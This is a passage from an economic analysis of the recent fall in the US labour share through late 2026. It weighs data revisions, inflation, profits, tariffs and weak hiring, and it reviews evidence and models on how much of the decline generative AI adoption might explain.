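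The second quarter of 2026 is the clearest example of a revision. The September release implied that the labour share had fallen by 3.4% of its value in a year. By November, FRED showed a fall of 1.8%, because BLS had raised its estimate for that quarter by about 1% and lowered the one for a year earlier. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve published a speech in which Barr, one of its officials, still gave the old second-quarter figure of 52.8%.

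On consistent data, the labour share fell by about half a percentage point in the third quarter, rather than the 0.1 points found by comparing 52.8% with the latest figure of 52.7%.

Such revisions are routine. The Bureau of Economic Analysis updates several years of national accounts each September, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) then recalculates pay and output. After the 2025 update, BLS changed its pay figures as far back as 2018 and cut growth in hourly pay for the second quarter of 2025 from an annual rate of 4.3% to 1.1%. Ordinary updates can be nearly as large. In June 2026, BLS cut pay growth for the last quarter of 2025 from 6.3% to 3.7%, which by itself lowers that quarter's labour share by about a third of a percentage point. A move of that size in a single quarter is therefore weak evidence of a real change in the labour share.

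The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In September 2026, the BEA lowered its estimate of employees' share of gross domestic income for 2024 from 51.8% to 51.4%, while the official share for the second quarter of 2026 went up.

### Testing for an acceleration

A fall in the labour share has accelerated if it is faster than the earlier trend after allowing for the business cycle and for revisions. Four tests can be run on the American figures:

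- **Slope:** the share is falling by more points per decade than it did in earlier periods.
- **Window:** the total fall is larger than in earlier periods of the same length.
- **Cycle:** the fall goes beyond what recessions and recoveries normally produce.
- **Agreement:** gross, net and corporate measures all show it.

The next table gives the slope for each period, calculated from its first and last figures. The index for the official share averaged about 100 around 2019, which corresponds to a labour share of 56.5%.

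| Points per decade | Employees' compensation ÷ gross domestic income | Official share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–2001 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2001–10 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| 2010–19 | +0.3 | No fall |
| 2019–25 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| 2019 to Q3 2026 | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The labour share has fallen much faster since 2019 than it did in the late twentieth century, after a decade in which it did not fall. The current fall is also more than twice as steep as Karabarbounis's median of 2.2 points a decade for 1996–2022. It is faster than the fall of 2001–10 when measured by employees' compensation, but slower when measured by the official share.

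The fall since 2019 has also been uneven, and much of its steepness comes from two abrupt drops. Employees' share fell by 1.3 points in 2022 and by another 1.3 between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. In the three years between, it fell by only 0.8 points, or 2.7 points a decade. That is about half the rate for the whole period since 2019, but still several times the rate of 1970–2001.

The window test also gives a split result. On employees' compensation, the recent fall of 3.7 points in about seven years is larger than the 3.5 points lost over the nine years from 2001 to 2010. The official share has fallen by about 3.8 points since 2019, but in the 2017 data it fell by at least four points in seven years, from 60% or more at the end of 2004 to 56.0% at the end of 2011. At its fastest, that earlier decline was also quicker than any since the pandemic. The official share lost 3.7 points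 in the two years to the end of 2010, compared with about 1.8 in the two years to the third quarter of 2026.

The recent fall in employees' share is 3.7 points measured from 2019 and 4.9 points measured from 2020, but most of the extra 1.2 points is the reversal of a temporary rise.

### Gross, net and corporate measures

The gross measures show falls of similar size. Counting everything that proprietors earn as pay changes the result by less than half a point.

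| Percent | 2019 | Latest | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official share, nonfarm business | About 56.5 | 52.7 (Q3 2026) | −3.8 |
| Employees' compensation ÷ gross domestic income | 53.3 | 49.6 (Q3 2026) | −3.7 |
| Employees' compensation plus all proprietors' income | 60.4 | 57.1 (Q2 2026) | −3.3 |

Employees' share of net income has almost certainly fallen since 2019, though by less than their share of gross income. For the net share to have stayed the same, depreciation would have had to rise from about 16% of income in 2019 to 22% by the third quarter of 2026, which is implausibly fast. In Bridgman's corporate figures, rising depreciation explained only a third of a 9% fall in the gross share over 36 years, whereas the recent fall is 7% in about seven years.

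DiSalvo and York's measure of the net labour share is only slightly below its level in the late 1940s.

For corporations outside finance, the BLS release of September 2026 makes it possible to estimate both a gross and a net share for the latest year. These firms produce about half of GDP. The price of a unit of their output pays for labour, for other costs (mainly depreciation, interest and taxes on production) and for profit. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, unit labour costs rose by 0.4%, other unit costs by 3.6% and the two combined by 1.4%. If labour was a fraction a of all costs at the start, then

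0.4a + 3.6(1 − a) = 1.4, so a ≈ 0.69

Unit profits rose by 17.8% and the price by 4.3%. If profit was a fraction p of the price, then

17.8p + 1.4(1 − p) = 4.3, so p ≈ 0.18

These fractions give the split of the price at the start of the year, and the growth rates give the split at the end.

| Percent of the price of a unit of output | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 56.6 | 54.5 | −2.1 |
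| Other costs | 25.7 | 25.5 | −0.2 |
| Profit | 17.7 | 20.0 | +2.3 |
| Labour ÷ (labour + profit) | 76.2 | 73.2 | −3.0 |

The published growth rates are rounded, so the levels could be off by a point or two, but the changes are clear. Labour's share of gross corporate income fell by about two points, nearly all of which went to profit. The last row, a rough net share that excludes depreciation, interest and taxes, fell by more. Applying the same fall to Baker's net corporate share, which was 67.8% in 2023, gives about 65% for mid-2026, below his figure for 1947. This is only an estimate, because his measure includes financial corporations and counts interest as income.

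All these measures show that the labour share has fallen since 2019 and that the latest year's fall was large. Whether the decline exceeds that of 2001–10 depends on the measure.

### The New York Fed's comparison with earlier cycles

The most direct test against past business cycles appeared in Liberty Street Economics in June 2026. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the official labour share since the pandemic with its path in the four cycles between 1979 and 2019. They lined up the cycles by the quarter when unemployment was lowest and averaged the share over four quarters to smooth out noise.

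They found that the share ended up 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. This fall is smaller than the one in the tables above, partly because their data stop earlier. Their estimate may also imply that the pre-pandemic share was below 56.5%. If it was 56%, the official measure has now fallen by 3.3 points, or about 4.6 points a decade.

Before 2000 the labour share normally rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the pandemic it rose sharply, declined modestly and then stayed flat, which looked more like this older pattern than the two cycles after 2000, when the share fell steeply and stayed down. The New York Fed economists concluded that the expansion would have to last longer before the share could be expected to rise again.

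They also tested whether the pandemic had moved activity towards industries that pay out less of their income to workers. They used an index that adds up the absolute changes in 14 sectors' shares of value added since a base year. If manufacturing shrank from 40% to 38% of a two-sector economy and services grew from 60% to 62%, the index would be four points. It jumped when the pandemic began, then fell back and settled at a lower level, whereas it kept rising in the periods starting in 1999 and 2007.

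The size of a reallocation between industries does not determine its effect on the labour share, but a shift-share decomposition can measure that effect. In the decomposition for 2019–24, the whole decline happened within industries, as it had around the two previous recessions.

The decomposition covers wages and salaries but not benefits, which accounted for more than a third of the fall in employees' share between 2020 and 2022. Most causes, from automation to higher markups, could produce a decline within industries, so finding the same split in three periods does not show that the same cause was at work in each.

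They concluded that the decline was not a distinct change, and that there was "little evidence that it will evolve differently from past episodes". But the past episodes in their comparison followed two different patterns. The share should eventually recover if this cycle follows the older pattern, while most of the loss will last if it follows the pattern since 2000.

### Two more quarters

When the New York Fed published its study on 24 June, the latest official figure was 53.7% for the first quarter of 2026. On consistent data, the share then fell by about 1.3 points in two quarters. That equals the average fall in the three quarters after each recession before 2017, but this fall came six years after the pandemic recession ended, while output was growing quickly.

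The two quarters weaken the New York Fed's finding on the cycle, because the share's path is no longer a modest decline followed by a flat stretch. At the same point after the 2007 peak, in late 2014, the share had stopped falling and was about to rise slightly. In the cycles before 2000, the share recovered late in the expansion. It has not done so this time, so its path now looks more like those of the two cycles after 2000.

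Two quarters of data are too short a record to overturn the earlier conclusion, and BLS halved the annual fall it first reported for the second quarter. Another upward revision of 1% to the latest figure would remove about half a point of the 1.3-point fall. The New York Fed's industry result also still stands, because it covers years up to 2024 and the quarterly releases do not break the fall down by industry.

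The December release suggests that the latest fall is uneven. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, unit labour costs fell by 0.8% in nonfinancial corporations as a whole but rose by 5.2% in manufacturing, where productivity fell by 0.1%. Unless factory prices rose by more than 5%, labour's share of manufacturers' sales went up. The recent fall therefore seems to be coming from outside manufacturing, which led the decline in the labour share before 2012.

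### Pay, prices and productivity

The September release breaks down the change in the official share over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and also gives figures for the previous year for comparison.

| Growth, % | Year to Q2 2025 | Year to Q2 2026 | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |
| Output prices | 1.9 | 5.0 | +3.1 |
| Productivity | 2.1 | 2.2 | +0.1 |
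| Labour share (pay − prices − productivity) | +0.1 | −3.5 | −3.6 |

Productivity grew at almost the same rate in both years, so it cannot explain why the share was flat in one and fell in the other. Higher inflation accounts for 3.1 points of the 3.6-point difference, and slower pay growth for most of the rest. The later revision reduced the size of the fall, but output prices rose unusually fast in the second quarter, at an annual rate of 7.4%, against 2.6% for hourly pay.

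Energy was part of the reason. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put consumer price inflation at an annual rate of 5.3% in that quarter, but 3.6% without food and energy. When the price of oil rises, American producers earn more for the same barrel, but their workers' pay doesn't rise immediately.

Inflation alone does not explain the fall, because the labour share kept falling after inflation eased. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.1% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Hourly pay grew faster, at 2.8%, but the share still fell because productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) called this the strongest productivity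 growth in six years.

Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947. The labour share was fairly steady for the first half-century after 1947. Recent years are unusual because pay has grown slowly relative to the value of output, not because output per hour has grown fast.

The earlier bout of inflation suggests that employees' share of income does not recover automatically after a fall. The share fell by 1.3 points in 2022, as prices rose faster than pay. If slow wage adjustment had been the only cause, it should have recovered as wages caught up, but it fell a little further in each of the next three years. In most other rich countries, labour costs have grown faster than profits since 2023.

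### Profits

Most of the income that has stopped going to workers has gone to corporate profits. The BEA estimates that profits rose by $384.0 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026 (revised from $400.9 billion) and by $206.0 billion in the third. According to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), corporate earnings in the third quarter were 23% higher than a year earlier, while nominal GDP was 6% higher. These figures imply that earnings rose from about 11.5% of GDP to 13.4% in one year. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) also reports that profits reached a record share.

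In the earlier calculation for nonfinancial corporations, profit was less than a fifth of the price of a unit of output, but higher unit profits accounted for about 3.2 points of the 4.3-point rise in that price, and labour costs for 0.2. The December release shows that this continued after the revisions, with unit profits up 18.7% in the year to the third quarter.

This does not explain why the money went to profits. Profits would have risen in the same way whether firms used high inflation to raise their markups, energy producers had a windfall, or new technology cut labour costs. Profits are also volatile. Unit profits barely grew in 2024 or 2025, so nearly all of the recent gain came within a year, and it could reverse as quickly. If it does, the apparent acceleration in the labour share's fall will probably shrink.

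### Weak hiring

American firms are producing more without adding much labour. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.2%. Payrolls grew by an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter and fell in November, though economists dismissed the drop as a blip (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*).

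Fewer hours do not by themselves lower the labour share, but weak hiring can if it slows pay growth by leaving workers with fewer outside offers. The evidence for this is mixed. Hourly pay growth slowed from 5.5% in 2024 to 4.3% in 2025, but it was still 4.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The slowdown is too small to account for much of the latest fall.

Firms can also meet a burst of demand with the staff they have, which raises measured productivity for a while. If they later hire to catch up, productivity growth will slow and some of the third quarter's fall will reverse. Mutikani notes that quarterly productivity figures are volatile. But AI could let firms expand without hiring, in which case the fall would last.

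### Tariffs

Tariffs can lower the measured labour share even if no firm changes what it pays. Suppose a shop imports a lamp for $100, pays a new duty of $20 and raises its price by $20. Imports are subtracted from GDP at their value before duty, so measured income rises by $20. That $20 goes to the government as a tax on production. The shop's payroll and profit don't change, but labour's share of income falls.

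Customs duties rose from $84 billion in 2024 to $265 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Federal government current tax receipts*. In FRED's quarterly figures, they were at an annual rate of $326 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about $243 billion more than in 2024. Employees' compensation was $15.8 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Income*. That was 50.9% of gross domestic income, which implies a total of about $31 trillion, so the extra duties are about 0.8% of income.

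If importers passed the whole duty on to their customers, as the shop did, employees' share in 2024 would have fallen from 51.4% to 51.0% (51.4 ÷ 1.008). That is about 0.4 points of the total 1.8-point fall between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. The effect on the official share is slightly larger, at about half a point out of roughly two, because that share covers only the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of GDP.

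The effect depends on who pays the duties. If importers absorbed them entirely through lower profits, total income would not rise and labour's share would not change. If firms recovered the whole cost by cutting pay, labour's share would fall by the full 0.8 points.

Tariffs cannot explain the falls in employees' share in 2026. Duties peaked at an annual rate of $364 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and had dropped by $38 billion by the second quarter of 2026. By the same arithmetic, that drop should have raised the share by a little under 0.1 points. Removing the tariff effect would leave employees' share at about 50% in the third quarter, still 3.3 points lower than in 2019.

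## How much of the recent fall is due to AI

Generative AI cannot explain all of the fall in the American labour share since 2019, because more than two-fifths of it had happened by 2022, before many firms used the technology. AI's part in the rest is harder to determine, because it can lower the share in several ways, some of which look like an ordinary rise in profits.

### How AI could lower the share

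Suppose an accounting firm earns $1,000 in fees, pays $600 in wages and has no other running costs, so its labour share is 60%. If it pays $20 for AI that replaces $100 of staff work, its income after that cost is $980, its payroll is $500 and its labour share is 51%. If it instead keeps everyone on the same pay and uses the AI to serve 10% more clients, its income is $1,080 and its labour share is 55.6%. AI can also help the best-run firms win clients from rivals that spend a larger share of their income on staff, which lowers the industry's labour share even if no firm's own share falls.

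AI also needs data centres, whose chips soon become obsolete. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that AI computing equipment loses 18% of its value a year, compared with 5% for ordinary equipment. A shift towards servers therefore lowers the gross labour share even if investors earn no more than before, just as the earlier shift from buildings to software did.

| Route | What it should leave in the data | Is it there? |
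|---|---|---|
| AI replaces tasks | Jobs or pay fall in occupations whose work AI can do, and the labour share falls most in industries that use it | Fewer young people hired and perhaps lower starting pay, but no clear link with industries' use of AI |
| Firms grow without hiring | Output per hour grows faster than its old trend while hours stay flat | Hours are flat, but productivity growth since 2019 is close to its long-run average |
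| Sales and profits concentrate | Profits rise most at firms that sell AI or use it well | Profits are at a record, with little evidence of how much AI contributed |
| Capital wears out faster | Depreciation takes a growing part of income, so the gross share falls more than the net share | Not up to mid-2026 |

### Adoption came after much of the fall

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. According to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, the share of firms using it to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The table shows these figures alongside the fall in employees' share of gross domestic income.

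| Period | Fall in employees' share, points | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–22 | 1.6 | Probably under 5% |
| 2022–25 | 0.8 | 4.6% (early 2024) to 10% (September 2025) |
| 2025 to Q3 2026 | 1.3 | 17–20% (December 2025 to May 2026) |

Part of the jump in the last row comes from a change in the survey question. In November 2025, the survey began to ask about AI use in any business function, including marketing and customer service (Federal Reserve, 2026). On the new question, use stayed between 17% and 20% over the following months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share of firms using AI also understates how many people work with it, because large firms adopt it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms but 32% when larger employers get more weight.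 In another survey, about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

Generative AI reached a wide public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can account for at most the 2.1 points that employees' share lost after 2022. Tariffs probably account for about 0.4 of those points, which leaves about 1.7, less than half of the total fall of 3.7 points.

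Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, thinks even this attributes too much of the fall to AI. He considers a falling labour share the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks and so can stand in for workers. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), he removed production taxes, including the new customs duties, from the income of the private nonfarm business sector. The labour share on this adjusted measure did not fall between ChatGPT's release and the first quarter of 2026.

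His correction is sound, but his data end just before the official share fell by about 1.3 points in two quarters. Customs duties were declining at the time, so something else caused that drop. AI would be a surprising cause of such an abrupt fall, because the proportion of firms using it had barely changed, unless firms that already had AI suddenly began using it much more. AI could also have an effect that other forces offset, leaving the total flat.

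### Hiring and pay in exposed occupations

Most studies look for AI's effect by comparing occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of their work AI could do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations had therefore fallen by about 19% relative to the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no such gap, and firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them.

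Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. It persists after they exclude technology firms or control for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they control for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, job advertisements also fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT, and fits the rise in interest rates better than it fits AI. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) also finds little sign of a separate AI effect.

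In August 2026, Kartik Athreya, the New York Fed's director of research, reviewed the bank's work on AI and concluded in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* (2026) that the effects on labour and hiring had so far been muted. In the bank's regional surveys, the proportion of service firms using AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, and the proportion of manufacturers from 16% to 26%, but very few firms had laid anyone off because of it. Some hired fewer people because AI automated tasks, and others hired more people who could work with it. The results were similar in the bank's 2026 survey, where just over a third of service firms using AI had retrained staff and far fewer had replaced them.

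This is good evidence against mass layoffs but weak evidence about the labour share. The adoption figures in Athreya's review were a year old when it appeared, and firms then expected to cut hiring further, especially of graduates. A firm that leaves vacancies unfilled while its sales grow also lowers its labour share without laying anyone off. *AI Market Power and Diminishing Labor Share*, from the investment company PIMCO, makes the same point that owners can capture most of the gains from AI without any rise in unemployment.

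Some studies find an effect on pay instead of jobs. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations within industries in official wage data. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 4.9% lower wages and no detectable change in employment. In online career and job-advertisement data, starting wages were 10.8% lower. Exposed workers also changed jobs less often, which suggests that they had fewer outside offers to bargain with. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) also finds that job-switching and job-finding fell more among exposed workers after the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

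These results conflict with the payroll study, where the adjustment so far appears in employment, not base pay. Exposure to AI also differs from use of it. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) tests whether jobs that consist mainly of carrying out work, rather than judging it, shrank faster in industries that were ahead in AI. It measures AI use in 198 industries by the share of staff who were AI specialists in 2016, which predicts later adoption fairly well. It finds no such relationship for 2022 to 2025.

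### Studies of the labour share itself

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, offer the most direct evidence that AI has lowered the American share. They used records covering almost all American employers from 2017 to 2024 and compared the same industry in different states. An industry was more exposed in a state where, before the pandemic, more of its staff did work that AI can now do. They report in a summary for the website ProMarket that one standard deviation more exposure, a typical gap between industries, raised output by about 10% and total pay by 4.8% by 2024. They conclude that the labour share fell by five percentage points.

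Their own figures imply a smaller fall. If workers receive 60 out of 100, a 4.8% rise takes their pay to 62.9 while output rises to 110, so their share falls by 2.8 points to 57.2%. The five appears to be the difference between the two growth rates, which is a percentage of the share, not a number of percentage points. Output also rises by 10% in the summary but by 7% in the paper's abstract. With 7% output growth and the same growth in pay, the share would fall by only 1.2 points. They also measure real output, so if AI made the product cheaper, income grew by less than output.

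A more serious problem is that the effects begin in 2021. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to early business tools such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, but so few firms used AI then that a 10% gain in output by 2024 is hard to credit to it. Industries with many programmers and writers also gained from remote work and online sales during the pandemic. *Execution and Evaluation* shows that, across sectors, the use of AI is strongly correlated with the use of cloud computing (0.92) and specialised software (0.90), which makes their effects hard to separate.

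Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, found that a doubling of AI patents by a region's inventors was associated with a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% in its labour share. They estimate that AI lowered the average region's share of 52% by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. Highly and moderately skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower pay. However, patents show where AI is invented, not where firms use it.

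The next table converts these results into rough effects on employees' share of American income, assuming that output does not change and nobody outside the exposed group gains. The payroll study's figure also assumes that young people in exposed jobs would have earned 2% of all pay. The wage study's figure assumes that pay falls steadily with exposure, so the average worker loses half of the 4.9%.

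| Evidence | Finding | Rough effect on the share, points |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), an investment firm's lower-bound estimate | $28 billion a year of lost pay | −0.1 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 19% fewer young workers in exposed jobs | −0.2 |
| Minniti and colleagues | AI patents in European regions | −0.1 to −0.3 |
| Azar and colleagues | 4.9% lower pay in highly exposed occupations | −1.2 |
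| Makridis and Johnston | Pay grows by less than output | −1.2 to −2.8 per standard deviation of exposure |

Only the last two are large enough to explain much of the 1.7 points that remain after tariffs. Both rely on comparisons within the country, which miss changes in wages and output that affect every industry. A pay gap between exposed and other occupations could mean that pay rose in the other occupations.

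### Productivity

Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argued in September 2026 that the recent productivity gains largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and cost control, including slower hiring by firms that hired too many people after the pandemic (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). In his view, AI has so far added only to the concentration of gains in a few large firms.

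The national figures support him on productivity, which has grown at close to its long-run average since 2019, so there is little extra growth for AI to explain. The burst of growth in the third quarter came after his remarks and may be an early sign of change. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that output had been rising for about two years while hours stayed nearly flat, and lists early effects of AI as one possible reason among several. Of the economists it surveyed, 70% expected AI to boost productivity modestly to moderately over the next three years, and 4% expected a transformative boost.

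Forecasts of AI's contribution often use Hulten's theorem, under which the economy-wide gain equals the savings on the affected tasks multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP. If AI cut the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP by 14%, productivity would rise by 0.7%. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) reports that Acemoglu used this method to estimate a gain of under 0.66% over ten years. It also describes a larger estimate by Alex Arnon and Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, in which AI affects 10% of GDP in the short run and 15% within two decades. The result depends almost entirely on which tasks a forecaster expects AI to do, and that list has been growing quickly.

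As with earlier automation, a small gain in productivity does not rule out a large effect on the labour share. If AI did its tasks at 20% lower cost than people, it could have caused the whole 1.7-point fall while raising productivity by only about 0.3% in total. Daco shows that AI did not cause most of the productivity growth, but not whether it lowered the labour share.

With so little extra output, that possibility would require average pay to be about 3% lower than it would have been without AI. The wage study by Azar and his co-authors finds a gap of roughly that size, but Makridis and Johnston find that hourly pay rose by about 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI.

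### Data centres, chips and profits

Spending on AI equipment has grown very fast. Net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023, according to customs data compiled by the economist Joseph Politano and cited by Roytburg. An imported server adds equally to investment and imports, so buying it adds nothing to GDP and does not change the labour share. Building the data centre around it creates construction jobs, which if anything raises the share.

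The effect comes later, when the servers earn income. To cover depreciation of 18% and a 5% return, one year's purchases of $450 billion would need to bring in about $104 billion a year. That is 0.3% of national income, enough to lower employees' share by about 0.16 points if none of it went to workers. Several years of such purchases would have a larger effect. But if customers do not pay enough to cover the cost, the depreciation comes out of the owners' profits and the gross labour share stays where it was.

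The accounts so far show no sign that AI is lowering the labour share through higher depreciation. The share of income that workers at nonfinancial corporations lost in the year to mid-2026 went to profit, not depreciation.

AI can raise profits before it changes how anyone works. Suppose an American company designs chips, has them made abroad and earns a large margin on them. Its customers count the chips as investment, which does not reduce their own value added, so the designer's profit raises national income while adding little to pay. AI developers contributed less because the leading ones were still losing money in mid-2026, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union argues in *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) that spending on AI has shifted firms towards capital, with most of the returns going to shareholders.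 Neither she nor Daco estimates how much of the rise in profits is due to AI, and oil producers and importers had other reasons to earn more or less in 2026.

### Projections and their assumptions

Economists who expect AI to greatly lower the labour share usually assume that it can easily replace people. Prakken, for example, expects the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to rise above one, where cheaper capital lowers the labour share, because AI agents are close substitutes for some workers and are quickly becoming cheaper. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) instead treats AI as a separate kind of capital that replaces people in some tasks but makes them more productive overall. In this model, more capable AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is well above the usual estimates.

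*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* uses the historical fall in the labour share, 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, as a benchmark and models how larger shocks would affect the European Union. It does not predict how much AI will automate. Each shock is the share of private-sector tasks, in percentage points, that moves from people to machines, minus any new tasks for people. The shock to public services is half as large. The pay column is calculated from the model's wage equation.

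| Private-sector shock | Years at the historical pace | Change in EU labour share, points | Growth in output | Growth in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5–10 | −0.9 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 5 points | 25–50 | −4.5 | 12.3% | 2.8% |
| 10 points | 50–100 | −9.0 | 28.0% | 6.4% |

Pay goes up, as in the earlier example with 100 tasks, because machines at first cost 20% less than people and firms can get all the capital they want. The historical pace is slower than the recent pace in the United States, where employees' share has fallen by about half a point a year since 2019. At that rate, a five-point fall takes ten years.

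In this model, spending on each task stays constant, so if machines took over 95% of tasks, workers would receive 5% of income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds a much larger share for workers because it sets the elasticity of substitution between workers and the machines they work with at 0.6. As machines make their tasks cheaper, people spend a larger part of their income on the tasks that still need humans. In the simulation, machines eventually do about 95% of routine tasks and 99% of cognitive ones, yet labour's share settles near 40%, or near 60% if new tasks keep pace with automation.

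That simulation also assumes that AI's owners can charge well above cost, which gives them about an eighth of all output. If their pricing power grows as AI spreads, that share could rise to a quarter. New tasks would not return that income to workers, because it comes from market power.

New tasks may also arrive late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that AI destroys jobs before it creates them, since firms can cut existing work sooner than anyone can build new kinds of business. The labour share could then fall for years and recover afterwards. The paper's estimates from past automation fit this pattern, with losses among incumbents and gains among later entrants, but both effects are small enough to be due to chance.

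### Telling AI from profits and the cycle

The three leading explanations for the fall in 2026 predict different things, as the next table shows.

| Observation | AI is replacing work | Margins rose for other reasons | Normal business cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the labour share falls | Mostly in industries that use AI heavily | Mostly where prices rose fastest | In most industries |
| Output per hour | Stays above its old trend | Stays near its trend | Jumps, then slows |
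| Hours worked as sales grow | Stay flat for years | Grow | Catch up after a delay |
| Pay for new hires in exposed occupations | Falls relative to other occupations | No particular change | No particular change |
| Prices in the affected industries | Eventually fall relative to others | Rise relative to others | No particular change |
| The share after several years | Stays low unless new tasks appear | Recovers if margins shrink | Recovers late in the expansion |

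Richard Audoly, one of the New York Fed economists who studied the fall since the pandemic, told Scheid that the share seemed to be declining across all industries, which fits a business cycle or a general rise in profit margins better than AI. Flat hours are consistent with AI, but also with firms waiting before they hire. The euro area has not had a similar fall, although firms there can buy the same AI, which is some evidence against AI as the cause.

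The Census Bureau could run a sharper test because it surveys firms about AI and holds their payroll and sales records. It could compare early and late adopters of AI in the same industry, tracking each group's payroll as a share of sales from several years before adoption. If AI is responsible, the two groups' shares should move together until the early adopters start using it, then diverge. If the shares diverged earlier, or fell together, the cause is more likely to be prices, profits or the business cycle.
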